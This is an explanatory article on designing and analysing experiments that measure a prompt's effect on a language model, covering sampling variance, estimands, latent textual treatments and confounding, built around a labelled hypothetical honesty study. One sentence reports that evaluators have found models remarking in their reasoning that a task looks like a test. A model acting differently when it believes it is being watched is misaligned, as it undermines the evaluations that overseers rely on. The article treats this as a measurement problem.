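# How to measure the effect of a prompt on a language model's behaviour

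## Prompts, answers and experiments

A prompt is the text a language model receives as input. A prompt experiment compares what a model produces under different prompts, usually to find out whether an added instruction makes its answers more honest, careful or accurate. The method comes from medicine and psychology, where researchers give some people a treatment, give others something else and compare the results. Some parts of this are easier with language models than with people, but language models also bring a few problems that drug trials don't have.

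Most prompts have at least two layers. The user types a question, and the company that runs the service puts a *system prompt* in front of it, a set of instructions that apply to the whole conversation and that the user rarely sees. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reproduces one from the AI company's chat apps. It contains thousands of words on refusals, tone, formatting and users' mental health, with sentences such as "Claude keeps responses focused, brief, and concise to avoid overwhelming the person". Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about system prompts, points out that further blocks follow this text, for instance on memory or web search, depending on which features are switched on in a session. Instructions from different layers can also conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a ranking in which instructions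 with higher authority should override those with lower authority, whether they come from OpenAI, developers or users. The effect of adding one sentence to a system prompt may therefore depend on the other instructions the model receives.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. According to Nette's software manual, *Options and Reasoning Effort*, this draw is why the same question gets a slightly different answer every time. The differences can grow, because an answer that happens to open with "Yes" will continue differently from one that opens with "That depends".

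*Temperature* is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature $T$ the software in effect raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% at $T = 1$, they have probabilities of about 84% and 16% at $T = 0.5$, and about 60% and 40% at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the software nearly always picks the most likely token.

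Setting the temperature to 0 has never made a model's answers fully repeatable. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists rounding in the computer's arithmetic, changes to the provider's infrastructure and silent model updates as reasons why outputs still vary. Anthropic also warns in its migration guide for developers that the setting never guaranteed identical outputs. The option is also disappearing. Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default. According to Nette, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on also reject the setting, while Google's Gemini silently ignores it, which can mislead experimenters who think it is working. Because answers vary randomly, researchers have to collect several and average them.

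### Why people expect prompts to matter

Every probability a language model assigns depends on the preceding text, so almost any change to a prompt shifts the distribution of answers somewhat. The interesting claims are that a particular instruction moves a particular property of the answers in a stated direction. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) call the testing of such claims *prompt science* and distinguish it from *prompt engineering*, the search for whatever text works best on a given task. Their example of a claim that could turn out false is that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics tests.

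Companies rely on prompts to influence how models behave. Developers train models to follow instructions, and Anthropic recommends prompting as the way to guide Claude Opus 5's behaviour.

The effect of an instruction depends on the model as much as on the text. The same Anthropic guide tells developers to delete self-checking instructions they wrote for earlier models, because Claude Opus 5 checks its work without them and checks too much with them.

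### An invented study

The following study is hypothetical, and all its numbers are invented. A company runs an assistant with an ordinary system prompt, and someone proposes adding the instruction "Consider how your answer affects everyone concerned." The system prompt with this sentence is the *treatment prompt*, the one whose effect the researchers want to measure. They compare it with the *control prompt*, which here is the same system prompt without the sentence.

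The test uses 200 dilemmas. In one, a seller asks how to describe a house with a damp cellar. In another, a manager wants a reference for a likeable but careless employee. Each dilemma is an *item*. The items are independent because no two are variants of the same story, so each adds new information. The model answers every dilemma $K$ times under each of the two prompts, always in a new conversation. Answers after the first are *repeats*. The study produces 400 answers with $K = 1$ and 4,000 with $K = 10$.

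The researchers then score each answer 0 or 1 on each of 12 values, including honesty and fairness. A property scored this way is an *outcome*. Before collecting any data, the researchers name honesty as the main outcome. Without the instruction, 70% of answers meet the standard for honesty, so the instruction could raise or lower that share.

That 70% is itself an estimate. If the researchers drew 200 fresh dilemmas from the same source and collected one answer to each, they might get 67% one time and 73% another. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and its true value caused by this kind of sampling. For a true share of 70% and 200 independent dilemmas with one answer each, it is

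$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 200} \approx 0.032,$$

or about 3.2 percentage points. A standard error covers only the sampling that the analysis takes into account. It gives no protection against, say, a source of dilemmas that has little in common with what users ask.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment by comparing two results for the same subject. In a drug trial, each patient has a *potential outcome* with the drug, $Y(1)$, and another without it, $Y(0)$. The average effect is the mean difference across patients, $\mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)]$. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) uses this notation, which comes from the older literature on causal inference. In medicine, researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient, because nobody can both take the drug and go without it over the same weeks. Trials therefore assign patients to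 groups at random and compare the group averages.

In a prompt experiment, the dilemma takes the patient's place. It has one potential outcome under the treatment prompt and one under the control prompt. Because the model draws its answers at random, each potential outcome is a distribution of possible answers. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) therefore holds the model's weights (the numbers set by training) fixed and defines the effect of a prompt on the probability that the output as a whole has some property. If honesty is scored 0 or 1, dilemma $i$ has probability $p_i(1)$ of an honest answer under the treatment prompt and $p_i(0)$ under the control prompt. The effect on that dilemma is $p_i(1) - p_i(0)$.

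A claim about a prompt's effect is a claim about the probabilities of different answers, and each answer is only one draw from them. If the question about the damp cellar gets an honest answer with probability 0.6 under the control prompt and 0.8 under the treatment prompt, the effect is 0.2, which is large. Yet a researcher who collects one answer under each prompt will see no difference 56% of the time, and 12% of the time will see an honest answer under the control prompt and a dishonest one under the treatment prompt.

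*Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) applies the framework to politeness. The researchers classified each prompt as polite or not, wrote the opposite version, and sent both to GPT-4-Turbo at the same time over separate connections. They then measured the length of each response. This gave them one sample of each potential outcome for every prompt, which isn't possible with a patient, who either receives a treatment or doesn't.

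### What sets a model apart from a human subject

A person who has thought through a dilemma once will remember it the second time. Psychologists call this carry-over, and it spoils many experiments that test the same people under two conditions. A model with fixed weights and a blank conversation keeps no trace of the earlier question, so researchers can give it the same dilemma under both prompts, as often as their budget allows. Holtzman and Tan call the chance to return to the same subject and alter one detail "a luxury that human studies do not have". *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to observe every query under several prompts, because performance differs widely between queries even under the same prompt.

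Holtzman and Tan also wrote that language models do not suffer from observer effects, meaning changes in behaviour that come from being watched. This now looks doubtful, because evaluators have found models that note in their written reasoning that a task looks like a test. Blinding is also difficult. Researchers can keep human participants from knowing which condition they are in, but *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that a model takes in the changed text and reconstructs a whole scenario around it. In an example Lin takes from earlier work on pricing, a model told that a product costs 8 dollars instead of 5 may infer that prices have changed across the whole market. Similarly, an instruction about "everyone concerned" could lead a model to treat the question as an ethics exam, and its answers might improve for that reason alone.

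A seemingly blank conversation may also draw on earlier ones, because chat apps now store memories. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list memory as on by default for its Free, Pro and Max plans. When someone tests a prompt in such an app, information from the control condition may carry over into the treatment condition unnoticed. Lin therefore recommends the API, the interface through which programs call a model directly, because it lets the researcher control what goes into each request. Even with the API, the researcher's own software may save a reply and return it when the same request is repeated, so that ten repeats produce ten copies of one answer.

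Tasks in long agent sessions are harder to keep separate, because the agent carries information from one task to the next by design. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows when it runs in Codex, the company's coding agent. The tenth task in such a session is not independent of the first, so the researcher has to treat the whole session as one unit.

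A model can change while its name stays the same. Lin cites a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 that found substantial shifts on several tasks. System prompts change too. On 19 November 2025, Anthropic added a passage to the system prompts of two models it had already released, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The passage, quoted in Willison (2025), states that Claude need not apologise to abusive users and can insist on kindness. Anyone who tested the control prompt in the chat app the week before and the treatment prompt the week after would have measured the combined effect of Anthropic's change and their own. Experimenters can easily guard against this by fixing the model version where the provider allows it, sending requests under the two prompts in random order over the same hours, and recording the dates.

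### How a before-and-after comparison misleads

Suppose the company skips the careful design. It runs the dilemmas once without the new sentence and once with it, finds that the share of honest answers is a few points higher with it, and announces that the sentence makes the assistant more honest. This can go wrong in five ways.

The answers are random, so if the company had run the control prompt twice, the two shares would probably have differed too. A difference of a few points may therefore be due to chance. More repeats reduce this error, at a rate that depends on how much the answers to each dilemma vary.

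Repeating each dilemma many times does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of dilemmas. The 200 dilemmas represent all the situations in which the assistant might have to be honest, and the instruction may work on family quarrels but fail on business deals. Lin warns against *pseudoreplication*, the error of counting repeated answers to one dilemma, such as a thousand answers about the damp cellar, as if each came from an independent subject. If the company also used different dilemmas before and after adding the instruction, the gain may only mean that the later set was easier.

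The company wants to know the effect of an idea, consideration for everyone concerned, but it has tested only one sentence expressing it. "Think about who your answer might hurt" expresses much the same idea and could have a different effect. Small changes to a text can matter a good deal. Lin reports work in which a model's moral judgements shifted when the label "Case 1" was changed to "(A)".

A poor control is harder to spot, because the comparison looks clean. The treatment prompt differs from the control prompt in length and tone as well as content, and any of these could change the answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. Merely paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant,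 so the 14.9% alone is not good evidence of gender bias. A fairer control for the company would be a *placebo prompt*, a sentence of similar length, format and tone that does not mention the people concerned.

Finally, the study scores 12 values, so a company that checks all of them has 12 chances to find an improvement. If the scores were independent, an instruction with no effect would still have close to an even chance of appearing to improve or worsen at least one of them at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If fairness had risen and honesty had stayed flat, the company might have announced the improvement in fairness instead.

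## Which effect is being estimated

Suppose the company reports that its new sentence makes the assistant more honest. The claim could cover only the 200 dilemmas in the test or every dilemma that users might bring, only those seven words or any request to consider other people, and only the one model tested or language models in general. These are different quantities, and one can be positive while another is zero. The quantity a study sets out to estimate is its *estimand*. Researchers have to choose it before they collect data, because it determines which items, wordings and models they need to sample.

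### Four meanings of "the effect of the prompt"

Write $Y_i(w)$ for the honesty score of an answer to dilemma $i$ when the system prompt contains the wording $w$, and $Y_i(0)$ for the score under the control prompt. The narrowest estimand is the average effect of one exact string on a fixed list of items:

$$\tau_{\text{list}}(w) = \frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200} \mathbb{E}[Y_i(w) - Y_i(0)]$$

The expectation here averages only over the random draw of answers, so with enough repeats the company could measure this effect almost exactly. That is useful to a developer who checks each new version of an assistant against the same 200 approved questions and cares only about those questions.

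An operator who wants to put the sentence into a live product needs its effect on the dilemmas that users will bring, of which the 200 are a sample. If $D$ is the distribution of those dilemmas, the estimand is

$$\tau_{\text{pop}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim D}[Y_i(w) - Y_i(0)].$$

The wording is still fixed, because the operator will paste in exactly this string and has no reason to care whether another phrasing would work as well.

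If the company wrote its sentence before looking at the dilemmas, the gap between list and population is ordinary sampling error. Tuning a prompt on the list is riskier. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves a bound that holds for every prompt up to a given length, including prompts chosen because they did well on the list. Performance carries over to the population when the number of items is much larger than the length of the prompt. It may not carry over when the prompt is long relative to the list, because a long prompt can be fitted to those particular items. The result concerns rates of growth and gives no exact threshold, but performance is much more likely to carry over for a seven-word sentence tested on 200 dilemmas than for a 2,000-word system prompt tuned on them.

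A scientist who claims that consideration for others makes a model more honest is making a claim about an idea, and the estimand has to average over the ways of expressing it:

$$\tau_{\text{idea}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim W}\,\mathbb{E}_{i \sim D}[Y_i(w) - Y_i(0)]$$

$W$ is a distribution over wordings. No complete list of wordings exists, so the scientist has to decide which sentences count as the same instruction and how much weight to give each one.

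Any of these three effects can also be averaged over models. If $\tau^{(m)}$ is the chosen effect in model $m$ and $M$ is a population of models, the average is $\mathbb{E}_{m \sim M}[\tau^{(m)}]$. This is the relevant effect for a paper that makes claims about language models in general, or for an operator who expects to change models later and keep the prompt.

A prompt that helps one model often fails to help another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model on other models, using the same chess puzzles. Of 49 such pairs, 31 showed a gain, 16 a loss and two no change. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model lowered the accuracy of five of the seven others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) transferred system prompts between eleven models on a test of logical inference, and accuracy changed by −1.4% on average.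 A prompt's effect can also reverse between generations of one developer's models. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) describes a set of reasoning rules that had helped an earlier OpenAI model on school mathematics. GPT-5 scored 94.00% with the rules and 96.36% with a simple request to think step by step. All three studies used prompts engineered for accuracy, and a plain request to consider other people may transfer better. The company would have to test that on several models before claiming it.

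### From a string to an idea

Most published claims about prompts are about ideas, and most experiments test strings. To get from "this string changed behaviour" to "this idea changed behaviour", a researcher needs three premises:

1. The string expresses the idea.
2. Adding the string changes nothing else that matters for the outcome.
3. Other wordings of the idea would have the same effect.

The company was thinking of people outside the conversation, such as the buyer of the house with the damp cellar. But "everyone concerned" also includes the user and, in the dilemma about the reference, the careless employee, who would be better off with a vague letter. The same seven words may therefore mean "don't deceive the buyer" in one dilemma and "be kind to the employee" in the other. The company could ask people who don't know the hypothesis what they think the sentence means, but the model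 may still respond to it differently.

A change in behaviour doesn't show that the prompt's meaning caused it, either. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) searched for and found irrelevant prompts that steer a model. These prompts mostly lost their effect on other models and other tests, apart from some carry-over between two sets of mathematics problems. An effect that doesn't transfer probably comes from the specific string rather than its meaning.

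The premise that nothing else changes is the hardest to defend. The sentence adds length, a command and a moral tone along with the idea. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment, because it combines the variable of interest with the words used to express it. The edit is well defined as a change of tokens, but nobody knows exactly what else it changes in the model's processing of the prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes a study that simulated Chinese participants with prompts in Chinese and American participants with prompts in English, so its results can't separate culture from language. Those researchers could have tried each identity in both languages. The company can't separate concern for others from moral tone as cleanly, because most sentences that express concern for others also have a moral tone.

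Adding more background to the prompt doesn't necessarily help. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that details added to hold the scenario constant become artificially prominent. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) recommends telling the model about the experiment, including which treatment the researcher randomises and from which distribution. That makes sense when the model stands in for human participants and has to predict what they would do. In the company's study, the explanation would add more text that the deployed assistant never receives, which would change the estimand.

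The alternative wording "Think about who your answer might hurt" emphasizes harm, and could make the assistant more evasive where the company's sentence makes it franker. That would violate *treatment variation irrelevance*, the assumption that all versions of a treatment have the same effect. Yang and colleagues list three responses from the causal inference literature for when this assumption fails: defining the treatment more narrowly until the versions no longer differ, varying the version and showing that the effect is stable, or estimating an average over versions under stated conditions. If the company narrows the treatment to its exact sentence, it solves the problem but gives up its claim about the idea the sentence expresses.

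Effects measured under two wordings can look more alike than they are. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) studied prompts that give a model a persona, and used the effects measured under one wording to predict those under another. The two sets of effects correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, but much of this came from a shared average shift, and subtracting it lowered the correlations to between 0.15 and 0.63. In all six pairs examined, estimating the effects afresh gave significantly better predictions than rescaling the old ones.

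The operator can ignore all three premises. If the sentence raises honesty only because it sounds like an ethics exam, users still get more honest answers as long as the model and the rest of the system prompt stay the same.

### Texts as treatments

Political scientists ran into this problem with speeches and advertisements. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, use the term *latent treatment* for a feature of a text that a researcher can change only by changing the text, such as whether an advertisement attacks an opponent. The researcher's coding rule assigns each text a value $Z$, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. All the other features that affect readers go into $B$, which the researcher doesn't observe. The effect of the latent treatment is

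$$\sum_b \big(\mathbb{E}[Y(Z{=}1, B{=}b)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(Z{=}0, B{=}b)]\big)\Pr(B{=}b).$$

The quantity being estimated is the effect of switching the feature on while keeping the rest of the text the same, averaged over the kinds of text that exist.

Assigning texts to readers at random is not enough to estimate the effect of a single feature of the texts. In an invented example from Fong and Grimmer, attacks in advertisements reduce turnout from 40% to 35% when the advertisement doesn't discuss policy, and from 50% to 39% when it does. Half of all the advertisements discuss policy, so the true average effect is −8 percentage points. But three quarters of the attacking advertisements avoid policy, compared with one third of the others. Average turnout is therefore 36% after an attack and 46.7% otherwise, a difference of −10.7 points. Random assignment made the groups of readers comparable,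 but the attacking advertisements still discuss policy less often than the others.

The simple comparison gives the right answer if the other features are equally common in texts with and without the treatment, or if they have no effect on the outcome. The company has one treatment text and one control text, and every feature that comes with the new sentence is present in the first and absent from the second. So the company has to assume that none of those features affects honesty.

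Fong and Grimmer call this problem *aliasing* and distinguish it from a limit on how far a result extends. Even if two texts differ only in the intended feature, comparing them gives a local effect, one that holds for texts like those two. Extending it to other texts requires assuming that the feature doesn't interact with the rest of the text. They reviewed 51 articles that two leading political science journals published between 2015 and 2019. Among the 29 survey experiments, 97% used one text per condition and 66% had a possible alias. More respondents would not have helped, because they don't increase the number of texts. Likewise, the company's 2,000 answers under the treatment prompt with $K = 10$ all test one sentence.

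Their remedy is to write many texts for each condition, measure the features that might interfere and adjust for them. This is easier with texts than with most other treatments, because every possible confounder is on the page and a researcher who thinks of one can code it. They also warn against adjusting for features that are consequences of the treatment, such as the hostile tone that is part of what makes an advertisement negative. The company therefore has to decide whether a moral tone is part of considering others or a separate feature, which more data can't settle because it depends on what the claim means.

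Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, automate the adjustment. An open-weight language model generates the texts or reproduces existing ones, and the researchers show each text to a randomly chosen respondent. They then extract the model's internal representation of the text, a long list of numbers, and train a neural network to compress it into a short summary of the features other than the treatment that influence responses. They compare texts with similar summaries but different treatments. They applied this method to biographies of political candidates and found that military experience affected how voters rated a candidate.

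The method depends on *separability*, which means that neither the treatment nor the confounding features may be a function of the other. A researcher must be able to imagine the same biography with and without military service. Separability leads to *overlap*, which means that a text with any given set of other features has some chance of including the treatment and some chance of lacking it. Imai and Nakamura also caution that generating the texts with a language model doesn't remove confounding by itself. A model that has learned which concepts go together may change several when asked to change one.

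A detailed enough summary of a text can destroy overlap, because it also records whether the treatment is present. In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) prove an upper bound on how much overlap can remain. Let $R$ be the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when guessing the treatment from the summary. Then the share of texts whose probability of treatment, given the summary, lies between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ is at most $R/\alpha$. If the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, at most 10% of the texts have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and the rest have few or no counterparts to compare them with. Neubrander and colleagues hide the words that define the treatment before they train the summary, so "I loved this book" becomes "I [mask] this book".

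Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) describe the same dilemma in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. A weak summary misses confounders, but a strong one predicts the treatment perfectly. They keep the strong summary and subtract the part of it that the treatment accounts for. Neubrander and colleagues object to erasing every trace of the treatment from a finished summary, because confounders also predict the treatment and erasing those traces removes some of the information about them.

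Nearly all of this work concerns human readers, such as voters and customers. Aliasing, the local effect and the definition of a latent treatment also apply to prompts, because they depend on how the texts differ and not on who reads them. The overlap requirement applies too, and a comparison of one treatment prompt with one control prompt fails it. Anyone can tell the two prompts apart without error, so $R = 0$ and no statistical adjustment can separate the idea from the rest of the sentence. The company needs more wordings, or a control prompt that shares the unwanted features.

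Random assignment of readers matters less, since the model answers every dilemma under both prompts. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, argue against estimating the effect of one exact text. Their example is a university catalogue, where almost every course description occurs only once and nobody wants to give every course the same one. They define the effect of a feature as the result of shifting the whole distribution of texts towards those that display it. A scientist could use that definition to measure the effect of an idea in a prompt. The operator, by contrast, will deploy one exact string and can run it on thousands of items.

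*Double machine learning* is a related technique for estimating a treatment's effect when many background variables also matter. One flexible model predicts the outcome from the background variables, another predicts the treatment from them, and the analyst relates what is left over in the outcome to what is left over in the treatment. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* applies this to features of prompts. The researchers converted queries and prompts into lists of numbers and compressed these to a few dimensions. They then estimated the gain from prompt $t$ over a baseline prompt on a query $x$ as

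$$\hat\tau(x,t) = \hat\theta(x)^\top (z_t - z_0),$$

where $z_t$ and $z_0$ are the compressed versions of the two prompts and $\hat\theta(x)$ measures how strongly each dimension matters for that query. For mathematics they used 185 problems and 201 prompts. The resulting model ranked prompts it had not seen more accurately than models without the causal step.

This tool is for choosing prompt strings. The researchers ran every prompt on every problem, so no prompt could look worse because it was given harder problems. The formula assumes that effects are linear in the compressed dimensions. Some of these dimensions correspond to recognisable patterns, such as how strict a prompt's constraints are, but a dimension can mix several features, so its effect may not be the effect of a single idea.

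### Opposite effects on different items

All four estimands are averages, so they can be zero even when the prompt has large effects that cancel out. Suppose the company's sentence raises the share of honest answers from 70% to 85% in 100 dilemmas like the damp cellar, where silence would hurt a stranger. In the other 100, which resemble the employee's reference, honesty hurts someone and the share falls from 70% to 55%. The average effect on the list, $\tau_{\text{list}}$, is then zero. But if three quarters of the dilemmas that users bring are of the cellar type, the effect in use is $0.75 \times 15 - 0.25 \times 15 = 7.5$ percentage points. The company would be wrong to conclude from a correct measurement of $\tau_{\text{list}}$ that the sentence has no effect in its product.

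Real models show swings much larger than these. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each one 100 times under every prompt. One prompt opened with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question". On one question the share of correct answers was 61 points higher with one opening, and on another question it was 63 points higher with the other. These are the extremes of 198 comparisons, so they probably overstate the true effects somewhat. But chance could hardly account for them, because with 100 answers per prompt the standard error of each difference is at most about 7 points. Across all the questions, GPT-4o's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two openings. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025)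 found the same pattern with threats and offers of money, and no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit.

Whether this matters again depends on who is asking. An operator who uses one system prompt for everybody needs the average effect over users' dilemmas, though a large loss on one type of dilemma may be reason enough to reject the sentence. A scientist who reports "no effect" because the average is near zero has shown only that gains and losses roughly balance on those items. The effect on each type of dilemma is also an estimand, and the company can name the types before it sees the data.

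### Percentage points and odds ratios

So far the effect has been a difference in percentage points. Many statistical models report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an honest answer are its probability divided by the probability of a dishonest one, and the odds ratio compares the two prompts:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p(1)/(1-p(1))}{p(0)/(1-p(0))}$$

Whether an instruction works better on hard or easy dilemmas can depend on which of the two scales the researcher uses. Suppose half the dilemmas are hard, with 50% honest answers under the control prompt, and half are easy, with 90%. The instruction raises these shares to 60% and 96%. The effect is larger on the hard dilemmas in percentage points (10 against 6), but larger on the easy ones as an odds ratio (about 2.7 against 1.5). A claim that the instruction "works better on hard dilemmas" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher names the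 scale.

The overall odds ratio can also differ from the odds ratio in every group. If the sentence doubled the odds in both groups, the shares would rise from 50% to 66.7% and from 90% to 94.7%. The overall share would rise from 70% to 80.7%, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.8, although it is exactly 2 in each group. Differences in percentage points don't have this problem, because the overall difference is the average of the differences in the groups. An operator can also read from them how many more honest answers to expect per hundred.

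Odds can still reveal shifts that barely change the final answers. Yang and colleagues changed the gender in short biographies and had the model Qwen3-32B choose between "professor" and "nurse". Changing a biography to female lowered the logarithm of the odds of "professor" by about 0.5. For a biography at even odds, that would cut the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the model was nearly certain about most biographies, so the share of answers that flipped was only 0.7 percentage points higher after a change of gender than after a paraphrase. A researcher studying bias in the model would report the shift in log-odds, even though people who use only its final answers would see almost no effect. Measuring that shift requires token probabilities, which Yang and colleagues note are not available for closed models such as Claude.

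Researchers also choose a scale when they turn repeated answers into a pass or a fail. Meincke and colleagues compared a prompt that specified the format of the answer with one that didn't. When passing a question required 100 correct answers out of 100, GPT-4o mini's pass rate was 12.1 percentage points higher with the formatting instruction. When 51 correct answers were enough, its pass rate was 1.5 points lower with the instruction, a difference well within chance. The company faces the same choice with $K = 10$. The average share of honest answers and the share of dilemmas with ten honest answers out of ten are different estimands, and the sentence could improve one without improving the other.

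## Random variation between answers to the same prompt

The company has to estimate either figure, the average share of honest answers or the share of dilemmas with ten honest answers out of ten, from a limited number of random answers. The simplest case is the average share under one prompt, here the control prompt, whose true share is 70%. The choice of dilemmas and the random draw of answers both add to the error, and the company can calculate the two parts separately.

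### Variation between items and between repeats

Let $p_i$ be the probability of an honest answer to dilemma $i$. The score of the $k$-th answer to that dilemma is

$$s_{ik} = p_i + e_{ik},$$

where $e_{ik}$ is the luck of the draw. It averages zero and, for a score of 0 or 1, has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. Averaging $K$ answers to the same dilemma leaves $p_i$ unchanged and divides the variance of the luck by $K$. Averaging over $n$ independent dilemmas then divides everything by $n$, so the variance of the measured share is

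$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right).$$

$\text{Var}(p_i)$ is the *variance between items*, and $\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$ is the *variance between repeats*. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) bases his advice about repeated sampling on this split.

In the company's study the variance between items is 0.09 and the variance between repeats is 0.12. The model would produce these figures if, for example, it were always honest on half of the dilemmas and honest 40% of the time on the other half. They add up to 0.21, which is the $0.7 \times 0.3$ in the earlier calculation for one answer per dilemma. With 200 dilemmas, the standard errors in percentage points are:

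| Answers per dilemma ($K$) | Answers in total | Standard error for dilemmas in general | Standard error for these 200 dilemmas only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| no limit | no limit | 2.1 | 0 |

Going from one answer per dilemma to five lowers the standard error for dilemmas in general from 3.2 to 2.4 points. Going from five to twenty requires another 3,000 answers and lowers it by only about 0.2 points. More repeats can't bring it below 2.1, because they don't show how the model responds to dilemmas outside the list. The last column excludes the variance between items, for developers who care only about a fixed set of approved questions.

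### Two ways to get the standard error wrong

With $K = 5$ the company has 1,000 answers, and an analyst might put them into the usual formula as 1,000 independent observations. This gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/1000} \approx 0.0145$, or about 1.45 points instead of 2.4. Lin warns about this mistake, which is called pseudoreplication. A 95% confidence interval based on this smaller error would contain the true share only about 77% of the time. The mistake gets worse with more repeats. With $K = 20$, the formula gives 0.7 points instead of 2.2.

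To avoid it, the analyst should average the answers to each dilemma, then divide the standard deviation of the 200 averages by $\sqrt{200}$. This works for any $K$, including 1.

The figure of 1.45 points would be correct for one answer to each of 1,000 different dilemmas. If a new dilemma cost no more than repeating an old one, the company should therefore always use new dilemmas. But a new dilemma usually costs much more, because somebody has to write and check it.

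Some benchmark developers instead run the whole test several times and mistakenly report the spread of the total scores as the margin of error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects that this spread reflects only the variance between repeats, because every run uses the same questions. The spread is also a poor estimate of that variance. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, estimates based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on the answers to each question.

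### How many answers to collect

Miller's rule is to raise $K$ until the variance between repeats, divided by $K$, is much smaller than the variance between items. In his example, the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12 between items and 1/6 between repeats. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the mean by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. For the company, the variance between repeats divided by $K$ is 0.024 at $K = 5$ and 0.012 at $K = 10$, against a variance of 0.09 between items. Ten answers per item would satisfy most readings of "much smaller", and five come close enough if answers are expensive.

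Repeating each question can help more when comparing two models or prompts on the same questions, because much of the variation between questions cancels and variation between repeated answers makes up more of the remaining error. For two invented models on 198 questions, Miller calculates that going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test would detect 80% of the time from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

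These calculations need the two variances, which a small pilot with two answers per dilemma can estimate. If a dilemma has probability $p_i$ of an honest answer, its two answers get different scores with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so half the share of dilemmas with disagreeing scores estimates the variance between repeats. The company should see disagreement on about 24% of its dilemmas. To estimate the variance between items, it takes the variance of the dilemmas' averages and subtracts the repeat variance divided by $K$. Without the subtraction, it would count some of the random variation between answers as real differences between dilemmas. With a single answer per dilemma, the standard error is still correct, but the company can't tell how much repeats would reduce it.

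### Reading the probability directly

A researcher does not need repeats if the prompt leads the model to answer a multiple-choice question with its first token and the software reports that token's probability, because this probability is $p_i$ itself. One request then reduces the variance as much as infinitely many repeats would. In Miller's example, the reduction is two thirds.

The company can't use this method, because honesty is a property of a whole letter or conversation, not of a single token. Miller also restricts the method to tests without written reasoning, since the probability of the final answer would depend on which reasoning the model happened to write. Token probabilities are unavailable for Claude and for some OpenAI models. Users in the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message from OpenAI's API stating that reasoning models do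 not support them, although one user still got some from GPT-5.1.

### Why a lower temperature doesn't help

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, even when a researcher can't read the probabilities, unless the researcher wants to study the model at the lower temperature. For example, a model might answer true/false questions in one token, again with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 it always picks the more likely token, so every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. This removes the variance between repeats but triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4.

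The variance was already 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, so a researcher who collects one answer per question gains nothing from the change. A researcher who collects many answers per question is worse off, because repeats could have removed the 1/6 but can't remove any of the new 1/4.

Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly across items between 1/3 and 1, the mean score is 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 at temperature 0. The variance between items rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

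For an experiment on prompts, this distortion is worse than the loss of precision. Suppose the company's sentence raises the chance of an honest answer from 40% to 45%. If the answer were a single token, the model would be dishonest every time at temperature 0 under both prompts, and the experiment would miss the effect. A rise from 40% to 55% would look like a jump from never honest to always honest. Longer answers don't follow this pattern exactly, but the company would still be measuring the effect at a temperature its users never get.

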